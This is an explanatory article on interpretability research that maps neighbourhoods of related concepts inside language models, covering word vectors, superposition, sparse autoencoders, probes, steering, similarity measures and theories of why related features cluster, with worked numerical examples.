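# Mapping neighbourhoods of related concepts inside language models

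## How researchers find concepts inside a language model

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, try to find out what these numbers represent. They often assume that a concept, such as fear, asthma or the Golden Gate Bridge, corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. With many such directions, they can map the concepts by measuring which directions are close together. A concept's neighbourhood is the set of directions closest to its own.

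Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept over many units. By 1991 Jeffrey Elman was tracking how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word.

### Word vectors

Modern concept maps descend directly from word vectors. In 2013 a team at Google trained a very simple network to predict the words around a given word. The network learned a vector for each word, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors, because similar vectors produce similar predictions.

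In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) regarded it as easy to show that "France" lies near "Italy", and set a harder test. They subtracted the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest", added the vector for "small", and looked for the word whose vector was nearest to the result, excluding the three words in the question. With well-trained vectors, the answer is "smallest". In the famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector nearest to "queen".

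Adding the vectors for two words can give a vector close to terms related to both. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) found "Volga River" among the closest entries to "Russian" plus "river". They attribute this to a word's vector being related to the logarithms of the probabilities of the words around it. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the product is high only for words that are likely to appear near both "Russian" and "river".

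The arithmetic was never as reliable as the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this sort but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

A bigger limitation is that each word has one vector, whatever the sentence. The vector for "play" has to represent both the theatre and baseball senses, and its nearest neighbours in GloVe are a mix of "playing", "game", "players" and "football". In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) computed a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, using the whole sentence around it. When "play" appeared in a sentence about an actress signed to do a Broadway play, its nearest neighbour was a "play" in another sentence about actors and their roles, while the nearest neighbour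 for a spectacular play in baseball came from a sentence about a player's fielding and hitting.

Researchers could no longer look up a word's vector in a fixed list. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied three models of the time and found that a single vector per word explained, on average, less than 5% of the variation among the vectors for that word's occurrences. Each vector now combined the word with its grammar, topic, tone and other context from the passage, so researchers had to separate a concept from everything else in the vector.

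### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, much like an old word vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Parts of each layer, called attention heads, copy information from one token's stream into another's, so the vector for "play" can pick up information from "Broadway".

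An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. In the residual stream, this list has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual entries need not mean anything. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept may therefore lie along any direction, and the architecture doesn't show which directions correspond to concepts. The stream also has limited space. By the same paper's estimate, halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons (the individual computing units) as the stream has dimensions to carry their output.

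### Concepts as directions

The claim that makes the search feasible is the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents each concept as a direction, adds directions to combine concepts, and scales them to show intensity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation is

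$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

A feature here is a direction or unit that responds to a recognisable property of the text. It can be a complicated function of the input, but the last step, from feature strengths to activation, has to be a plain sum.

They expect this because a network mostly multiplies and adds. If a concept has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas decoding a more tangled arrangement would take several layers. This argument is about efficiency, so it allows for exceptions. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later conceded that the 2022 wording had combined the claim that features behave linearly, meaning they add and scale, with the claim that each feature is one-dimensional, meaning it lies along a single line. He thinks the first claim matters far more, since a concept that fills a plane can still be added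 and scaled.

Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version, but most work that invokes the hypothesis needs only the weak one, which is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues from steering experiments that researchers should stop building on the hypothesis.

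Superposition lets a model store more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. In $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Using these directions causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, it also produces a small activation along every direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to its own.

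Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The features in the pentagon interfere with each other. When one is present at strength 1, the two nearest directions read 0.31 and the two farthest read −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting a small fixed amount from each reading and then replacing negative values with zero. The scheme breaks down when several features are present together, so it is useful only when features are rare.

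Because of superposition, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't find concepts just by examining neurons one at a time. They need to recover the directions, and two methods for doing this are widely used.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features chosen from a large set, called its dictionary. The method grew out of work on sparse coding in the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply it to language models. The researcher runs a lot of text through the model, saves the activations and trains the autoencoder on them, without needing any labels.

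The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' decoder vectors $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector $b$:

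$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

A decoder vector is the direction a feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active, and these vectors are what most feature maps plot. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the saved activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price. (Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ closes a loophole. Otherwise training could make the strengths tiny and the decoder vectors huge, and avoid the charge.)

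A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose activations have three entries, the dictionary has five features, and the activation to rebuild is (3.1, 4, 2.1). For simplicity, let each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder vector, and let $b$ be zero.

| Feature | Decoder vector | Product with the activation | Constant | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disease | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.06 | −0.06 | 5 |
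| question | (0, 0, 1) | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2 |
| French | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.72 | −1 | 0 |
| code | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.08 | −0.1 | 0 |
| sport | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.1 | 0 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the text was presumably a question about a disease. The rebuilt activation is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (5 + 2) = 0.07, so the loss is 0.09. Switching off "question" would reduce the penalty by 0.02 but raise the error to 4.42, so the loss would be much higher. With $\lambda$ at 3, the loss is 21.02 with both features and 19.42 without "question", so dropping it is better. A high $\lambda$ therefore gives explanations that use fewer features but miss parts of the activation.

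The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Some features in a dictionary never activate. Researchers call these dead and the rest alive.

Later autoencoders enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes it, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each activation. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold and penalizes the number of active features, regardless of their strength, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU autoencoders on the Qwen3 models.

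These methods all assume that the model computes features, that each feature is a single direction, that features combine by addition, and that only a few are present at once. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out these assumptions. No term in the loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Afterwards, a person or, more often these days, another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it.

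### Concept vectors

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can use a method that takes much less compute. They collect texts that have the concept and texts that don't, run both sets through the model, and average the activations of each set. The concept vector is the average with the concept minus the average without it.

Suppose two texts about disease give the activations (4, 5, 1) and (6, 5, 3), and two texts on other subjects give (1, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 1). The averages are (5, 5, 2) and (2, 1, 2), and the difference between them, (3, 4, 0), is the concept vector. The third entry varied between texts but was unrelated to disease, so it cancelled out. Scaled to length 1, the vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the same direction as the "disease" feature in the toy dictionary, though this agreement is not guaranteed in a real model.

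Subtraction removes only what the two sets of texts share. If the disease texts are also more formal than the others, the vector will partly represent formality. Ideally, then, the two inputs in a pair should differ only in the concept being studied. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) defines its directions from pairs like that. Such pairs are easy to find for words like "king" and "queen", but it is less clear what the counterpart of a text about asthma should be.

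### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about the concept, although the model may not use it.

Probe weights and concept vectors are lists of the same length, but they aren't interchangeable, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A concept vector describes how far activations move when the concept appears, and a probe describes how to take a measurement, so a change of units affects them differently. For example, doubling the first entry of every activation changes the concept vector (3, 4, 0) to (6, 4, 0), but a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) must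 become (0.3, 0.8, 0) to give the same readings.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing it, to see how the output changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that if a concept has a single direction, that direction offers a way to control the concept. Adding (3, 4, 0) to the toy activation (2, 1, 2) gives (5, 5, 2), the average activation for disease text, and researchers hope the model will then start to write about disease. To remove the concept from (5, 5, 2), they first measure how far the activation extends along the direction. They multiply it entry by entry with (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is (3, 4, 0) scaled to length 1, and sum the results to get 7. They then subtract 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), an activation with no disease component. Because removal uses the scaled vector, the original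 length of the concept vector affects only addition.

### Measuring closeness and drawing the map

The usual measure of how close two directions are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the vector for asthma is (3, 4, 0) and the vector for bronchitis is (4, 3, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If the vector for carburettor is (−4, 3, 5), its products with asthma add up to −12 + 12 + 0 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling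 the length of the asthma vector changes neither result, because the cosine depends only on direction.

Cosines in a real model are easier to interpret when compared with those of random pairs. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far beyond chance, even though it looks small. With raw activations, a high cosine can be misleading too. Ethayarajh found that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the activations of any two random words had a cosine of almost 1, because all the activations lay in a narrow cone. If random pairs score 0.99, a pair that scores 0.95 is less alike than average. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average score of random pairs. Concept vectors largely avoid the problem, because subtracting one set of activations from another cancels any offset they all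 share.

Cosine also depends on the scale of each axis. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if you double the first entry of each, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6. Rotating the space does not change any cosine. Yao and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis itself does not require a notion of angle, although the evidence people offer for it uses angles.

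To find a neighbourhood, researchers compute the cosine between a chosen vector and all the others, then keep the vectors with the highest values. They use three standard tools to see thousands of vectors at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. A plot of the top two directions preserves as much of the spread as a flat projection can. K-means clustering sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. UMAP lays the vectors out on a page so that close neighbours stay close, but the distances between far-apart groups mean little.

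Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped the 36,864 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, and a separate program turned each description into a vector. The researchers then applied UMAP repeatedly to these vectors, not to the features' decoder vectors, to get maps at several levels of detail. One cluster, about punctuation, contains a feature for the ends of sentences (full stops and ellipses), another for a wider range of sentence boundaries, and a rare one, visible on zooming in, for dashes and list markers. Two features are neighbours on these maps if their descriptions are similar, even if they point in quite different directions inside SmolLM2.

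## What it means for two concepts to be close, and why related ones end up close

Two features can be close because they point in similar directions, because they are active on the same text, or because they change the model's output in similar ways. A map of decoder vectors shows only the directions. If "asthma" lies next to "bronchitis" on such a map, it is tempting to conclude that the model also uses the two together or treats them alike, but that needs separate evidence. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out a formula for each kind of closeness and worked out how much one reveals about another. (An SAE is a sparse autoencoder, and a latent is one of its features.)

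### Three measures of closeness

Let $d_j$ be the decoder vector of feature $j$, scaled to length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder vectors:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

Researchers can compute it from the dictionary alone, without running any text through the model.

Co-activation does require text. Let $h_j(x)$ be the strength of feature $j$ on token $x$. With sums that run over every token in a sample, co-activation is

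$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

This is the cosine formula again, applied to two lists of strengths with one entry per token. Strengths are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the features are never active on the same token and 1 when their strengths are always in the same proportion.

Suppose two features are each active on 10 tokens, always at strength 1, and 5 of those tokens are the same. The products add up to 5 and each feature's squares add up to 10, so co-activation is 5/√(10 × 10) = 0.5. Whether 0.5 is high depends on how common the features are. Two unrelated features that are each active on 10 tokens would overlap on about 5 by chance in a sample of 20 tokens, but would almost never overlap that much by chance in a sample of a million. The formula doesn't correct for this, so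 two features that are active on nearly every token get a high score even if they are unrelated.

To measure causal similarity, researchers take a feature's contribution out of the activation, let the rest of the model finish its computation, and record how the output changes. If $a$ is the activation and $F$ is everything the model does from there to its scores for the next token, the change is

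$$e_j(x) = F(a - h_j d_j) - F(a)$$

and causal similarity compares the changes for two features:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x e_j(x) \cdot e_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \lVert e_j(x)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x \lVert e_k(x)\rVert^2}}$$

It ranges from 1, for the same effect on the same tokens, to −1, for opposite effects. Suvorikova and colleagues leave out a fourth kind of closeness, between the written descriptions of two features, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler mapped.

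### Close in one sense and far apart in another

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and co-activation don't constrain each other. Either can be 1 while the other is 0, even in a dictionary that rebuilds every activation perfectly.

Two features can have the same direction without ever being active on the same token. Suppose that all the activations in a sample lie along a single direction, which represents pain. One feature is active when the pain's strength is up to 2, and another when it is above 2. Both decoder vectors point along the pain direction, so their cosine is 1, but no token activates both features, so their co-activation is 0.

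For the reverse case, suppose every text in the sample that mentions a dose is also formal in tone, and the two properties always have equal strength. The dictionary has one feature for doses and one for formality. Their decoder vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but their co-activation is 1.

The proof shows that such dictionaries are possible, not that they are common. On ordinary text, related features may well tend to score high on both measures. But someone who has measured only one can't infer the other.

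Something similar can happen through feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does, although the general concept applies. Suppose a "disease" feature is active on 10 tokens and an "asthma" feature on 5 of them, all at strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. Their cosine is 0, and their co-activation is 5/√(10 × 5) = 0.71. A second dictionary, trained on the same activations, uses "disease" only for the five tokens about other diseases. On the asthma tokens, a single feature replaces both old ones and points halfway between their directions. The cosine between "disease" and "asthma" is now 0.71 and their co-activation is 0, although the language model hasn't changed. These numbers follow from an idealised model of absorption by Suvorikova and colleagues. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second has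 fewer active features, so a training penalty on active features favours it.

### How causal similarity depends on the other two

Causal similarity has a simple relation to co-activation if the rest of the model is linear, at least for small changes. Suppose that shifting the activation by any vector $v$ shifts the output by $Jv$, where $J$ is the same matrix for every token. Removing feature $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j J d_j$. The strength $h_j$ varies from token to token but $J d_j$ doesn't, so it comes out of the sums, and the formula splits into two factors:

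$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) \times \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

The second factor is a transformed cosine. It compares the two decoder vectors after the rest of the model has acted on them.

Suppose only two next words matter, and the two features that are each active on 10 tokens and together on 5 move the scores of those words by (1, 0) and (4, 3). The cosine between these effects is 4/5 = 0.8, so causal similarity should be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The full formula gives the same result. The dot product of the effects is 4 on each of the 5 shared tokens, for a total of 20. The squared lengths of the effects add up to 10 × 1 = 10 and 10 × 25 = 250, and 20/√(10 × 250) = 0.4.

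The transformed cosine is never larger than 1, so causal similarity can't exceed co-activation. Two features that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0, even if each makes the word "inhaler" more likely when active. This makes causal similarity less useful for testing whether a model treats two diseases alike, since texts often discuss one disease at a time. The transformed cosine alone would be more informative there.

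The ordinary cosine and the transformed one can differ a great deal. Two decoder vectors in the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 and would be immediate neighbours on any map. But if the later layers use only the second entry, the features push the output in opposite directions, and their transformed cosine is −1. Conversely, two features at right angles can have identical effects if the later layers use only the sum of the two entries.

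In a real model, $J$ changes from token to token. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a similar limit still holds, with co-activation weighted by the size of the effects, but it is no longer a simple product. Removing a whole feature may also be too big a step for a linear approximation. Their example is the function $z + Kz^3$. Its slope at zero is 1 for any $K$, so the linear estimate of the change from a step of 0 to −1 is −1, but the actual change is −(1 + $K$).

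### Words that keep the same company

None of these formulas explains why related concepts should end up close in the first place. The oldest explanation starts from the text. As *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, the Google method for learning word vectors, is connected to the factorisation of a table of co-occurrences. The table has a row and a column for every word. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is their pointwise mutual information,

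$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two appear near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. Suppose "asthma" and "inhaler" each appear in one passage in 1,000. If they were unrelated they would share one passage in a million. If they actually share one in 10,000, the ratio is 100 and the entry is log 100, or about 4.6. Unrelated words get an entry of 0.

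Factorising the table means finding a short vector for each word so that the dot product of any two vectors is close to the entry for that pair. Words that often appear together therefore get vectors with a large dot product. A vector with a few hundred numbers can't reproduce tens of thousands of entries exactly, so training keeps the patterns that many words share. This also places words close together if they appear alongside the same other words, such as two diseases with the same symptoms, even if they rarely appear with each other.

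Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this theory to derive the positions of whole groups of words. They found that how often two months appear together, after allowing for how common each month is, depends almost entirely on the time between them. Shifting both months by the same amount, as from January and February to June and July, therefore changes almost nothing. They prove from this symmetry that the word vectors for the months must form a ring in calendar order. The same approach puts historical years along a curve, with nearby years close together.

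These predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia, larger text-embedding models, and the activations of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, which are not evenly spaced, the researchers calculated the positions numerically, assuming that the co-occurrence of two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The main patterns again resembled those in the trained models.

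In their most informative test, they took the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia and removed every entry for a pair of months. Vectors of 1,000 numbers computed from the remaining entries still put the months in a ring in the right order. (They left May out of the plot because the word has other meanings.) The order could still be recovered from how often each month appeared with other words. "Ski", for example, appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

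Words that vary with the season also explain why the ring of months is so robust. If there are many such words, the seasonal pattern in the table grows with their number, while deleting the entries that pair the 12 months with each other removes only 144 entries. In this theory, neighbourhoods depend on the combined effect of many words. If the same holds for diseases, a model could place two rare diseases close together without having seen a text that mentions both.

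The proofs apply to word vectors, and extending them to language models takes a further argument. Karkada and colleagues point to studies in which language models learned pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, so later learning may build on an existing arrangement. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* studies simplified models trained to predict the next token, and describes concepts as emerging from the principal components of the training data's statistics. Neither theory covers everything a transformer does with context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the months formed a better ring with each successive layer, and Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how this happens. They also do not explain why concepts in a hierarchy have the geometry they do.

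If co-occurrence is the whole explanation, we can learn very little about reasoning from a neighbourhood. Word2vec forms the same rings and curves, and it has no later layers to use them. A language model might still use this arrangement. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover a year or a location from it, so later layers could too. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on the model, because the map would look the same either way.

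### Correlated features in a crowded space

Co-occurrence theory explains which words should be close, but superposition seems to require features to be far apart, because they interfere with one another when they share too few dimensions. The 2022 toy network arranged its features in a pentagon, as far apart as possible, but those features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

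The toy models of 2022 included some correlated features, and training placed these close together only when space was short. With enough room, it put features that occurred together at right angles, so that they didn't interfere. With less room it put them side by side, and with still less it merged them into one direction that represented both. One experiment used three pairs of features, and the two features in a pair were always present or absent together. When the features were rare, the six formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As they became more common, each pair merged into one direction.

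Researchers continued to regard interference between features as harmful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) noted that interference between weights could be helpful, but that interference between features always seemed harmful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference between features is not always harmful for realistic text.

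They divided Wikipedia articles into about 1.6 million training passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. A small network had to compress this list of ones and zeros into far fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the network's reading for the word is

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

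Here $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and $b_i$ is a learned constant. The sum is the interference from all the other words in the passage.

Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 0.6, and their dot product is 0.4. In a passage with both words, the output for each word, before the constant is added, is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is correct. In a passage with only "December", the output for "Christmas" is 0.4 when it should be 0. If the words usually appear together, this interference helps more often than it hurts, and a negative constant followed by the ReLU can remove much of the error. In the trained network, a passage that named all twelve months produced almost no false output for "Christmas", because the interference from different months nearly cancelled out.

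Placing related words together also allows smaller weights. To keep features apart and filter out the interference, the network needs directions of about length 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, or 10,000 if it represents every word. If the data vary along only 200 dimensions, an arrangement that exploits the correlations needs a total of 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, should therefore favour clusters. Consistent with this, the network's word directions formed clear clusters for verbs, personal names, sports and so on with 200 dimensions. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, and adding weight decay restored them.

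The network partly inferred the Beatles from words that usually appear with the band's name. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly rebuild it. It did much better in real passages, and the surrounding words helped in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

Unlike co-occurrence alone, this theory predicts that closeness depends on how much space the network has. One experiment used 12 artificial features, correlated like the months, and kept the correlations the same while varying the number of dimensions. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring. With 6 to 10 it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 they were all at right angles. In the Wikipedia network, the months lost their arrangement at a smaller size than the Roman numerals did. So a concept may have no close neighbours in a model simply because the model has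 enough room to keep it separate.

The network in these experiments is much simpler than a language model and ignores word order. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full mathematical account of when correlated features cluster and when the network filters out their interference instead. The network also doesn't reason. It registers "Beatles" more strongly when a passage contains the band members' surnames because it associates those words, and it gets this wrong when the names appear in a passage about something else.

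They also describe a case that correlation can't explain. They trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver, using 1,000 cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. Nearby cities still ended up with similar coordinates inside the network, and a probe trained on some of the cities could place the others correctly on a map. Keeping only the dimensions that held the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing those dimensions reduced it to 22%, about what guessing among four directions would give. Nearby cities were close together inside the network because the task required their coordinates.

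A cluster can arise from correlation or from a quantity that the model computes with, and the two may look alike on a map. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of features matches which features are active together. If it does, correlation is enough to explain the cluster, but if neighbouring features are not active together, the model may be computing something with their positions. They ran this check on small networks with known data and leave larger models to future work.

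Another explanation, from early work on sparse autoencoders in 2023, is that features cluster because they have similar effects on the output. If two features should both make the same words more likely, giving them similar directions is an easy way to achieve this, because later layers then respond to both in the same way. This explanation bears most directly on how a model reasons, because it concerns what the model does with a concept. It is also the one that a high cosine similarity can't confirm, because nearly parallel features can have opposite effects.

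### How close is too close

Something must also keep neighbours from merging. In July 2024, Anthropic pointed out a conflict for features that form a continuous family, such as angles or dates. Neighbouring features in the family are almost parallel by definition, but later layers have to tell them apart, even though reading one direction also picks up whatever lies along nearby directions.

If the directions for two neighbouring dates have a cosine of 0.99, a later layer that reads the direction for 4 May gets 1 when the date is 4 May and 0.99 when it is 5 May. A little noise from other features is enough to hide the difference. With a cosine of 0.8, the readings would be 1 and 0.8, which are much easier to distinguish. If this argument is right, a model will spread such a family of concepts over more dimensions than its basic shape requires. A ring fits into two dimensions, but the model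 may bend it through several more to separate the neighbours. Anthropic warned that researchers who keep only the two or three dimensions with the clearest pattern, and dismiss the rest as noise, may throw away the part that sets the distances.

When Anthropic made this argument, there was little evidence for it. In a preliminary experiment in May 2023, its researchers had arranged many features around a circle and varied how finely a small network had to distinguish positions on it. They saw signs that the network broke the continuous circle into separate units, but suspected that the result at the finest scale was a failure of training.

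*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provided a more substantial test by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, kept track of the number of characters in a line of text so that it could start a new line in time. The model had to represent counts from 1 to 150. If the counts were arranged along a single straight line, either the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous or the steps between neighbouring counts would be too small to detect. If each count had its own perpendicular direction, the counts would take up 150 dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations for each count and found that 6 dimensions contained 95% of the variation among the averages, which lay along a curve that twisted through all six.

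Neighbouring counts had similar directions, but the cosine between two counts became negative as they got further apart, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation that involved no language. They confined 100 points to a sphere in 6 dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The negative cosines were a by-product of packing many directions into a small space, although a negative cosine would normally suggest that two concepts are opposites.

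In this case the model did use the arrangement. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's prediction about whether to start a new line changed. The ripples alone could not have shown that the neighbourhood affected the model's behaviour, since the simulated points had them too.

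## Neighbourhoods found in features learned without labels

The researchers who mapped character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku knew which concepts they were looking for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts. If neighbouring features still look related, their directions carry some information about meaning that nobody specified.

### Clusters in a one-layer model

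In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic published features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They pooled the feature directions from dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features and laid them out with UMAP. Features for Arabic script formed a tight cluster, as did features for base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

In the base64 cluster, the smallest dictionary had one feature and the middle-sized one had three. One of these three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers couldn't at first see what activated the third, but they found that it responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction few people would have thought to look for.

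Neighbouring features in these clusters had different effects on the model's next-word predictions. One feature, for the word "the" in mathematical prose, made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the largest of the three dictionaries, a more specific version of this feature raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

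The clusters might have come from the text alone. To check, the researchers shuffled the entries in each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new dictionary on the scrambled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the rest were active on mixtures of passages that the researchers couldn't describe sensibly. They concluded that the trained model had added structure of its own. They based this conclusion on individual features, so it doesn't show how much of the clustering would survive the scrambling.

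### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic later called the features of this small model rather superficial. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They reissued the paper as a preprint in May 2026. Besides the dictionary of about 34 million features, they had trained two smaller ones on the same layer, with about 1 million and 4 million features. For a chosen feature, they looked at the features from all three dictionaries whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to its own.

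The features close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge included features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, all elsewhere in the region, were somewhat further away. Features for tourist attractions on other continents, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. Relatedness therefore faded gradually with distance. Anthropic's summary for general readers also lists nearby features for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Alfred Hitchcock film set in the city.

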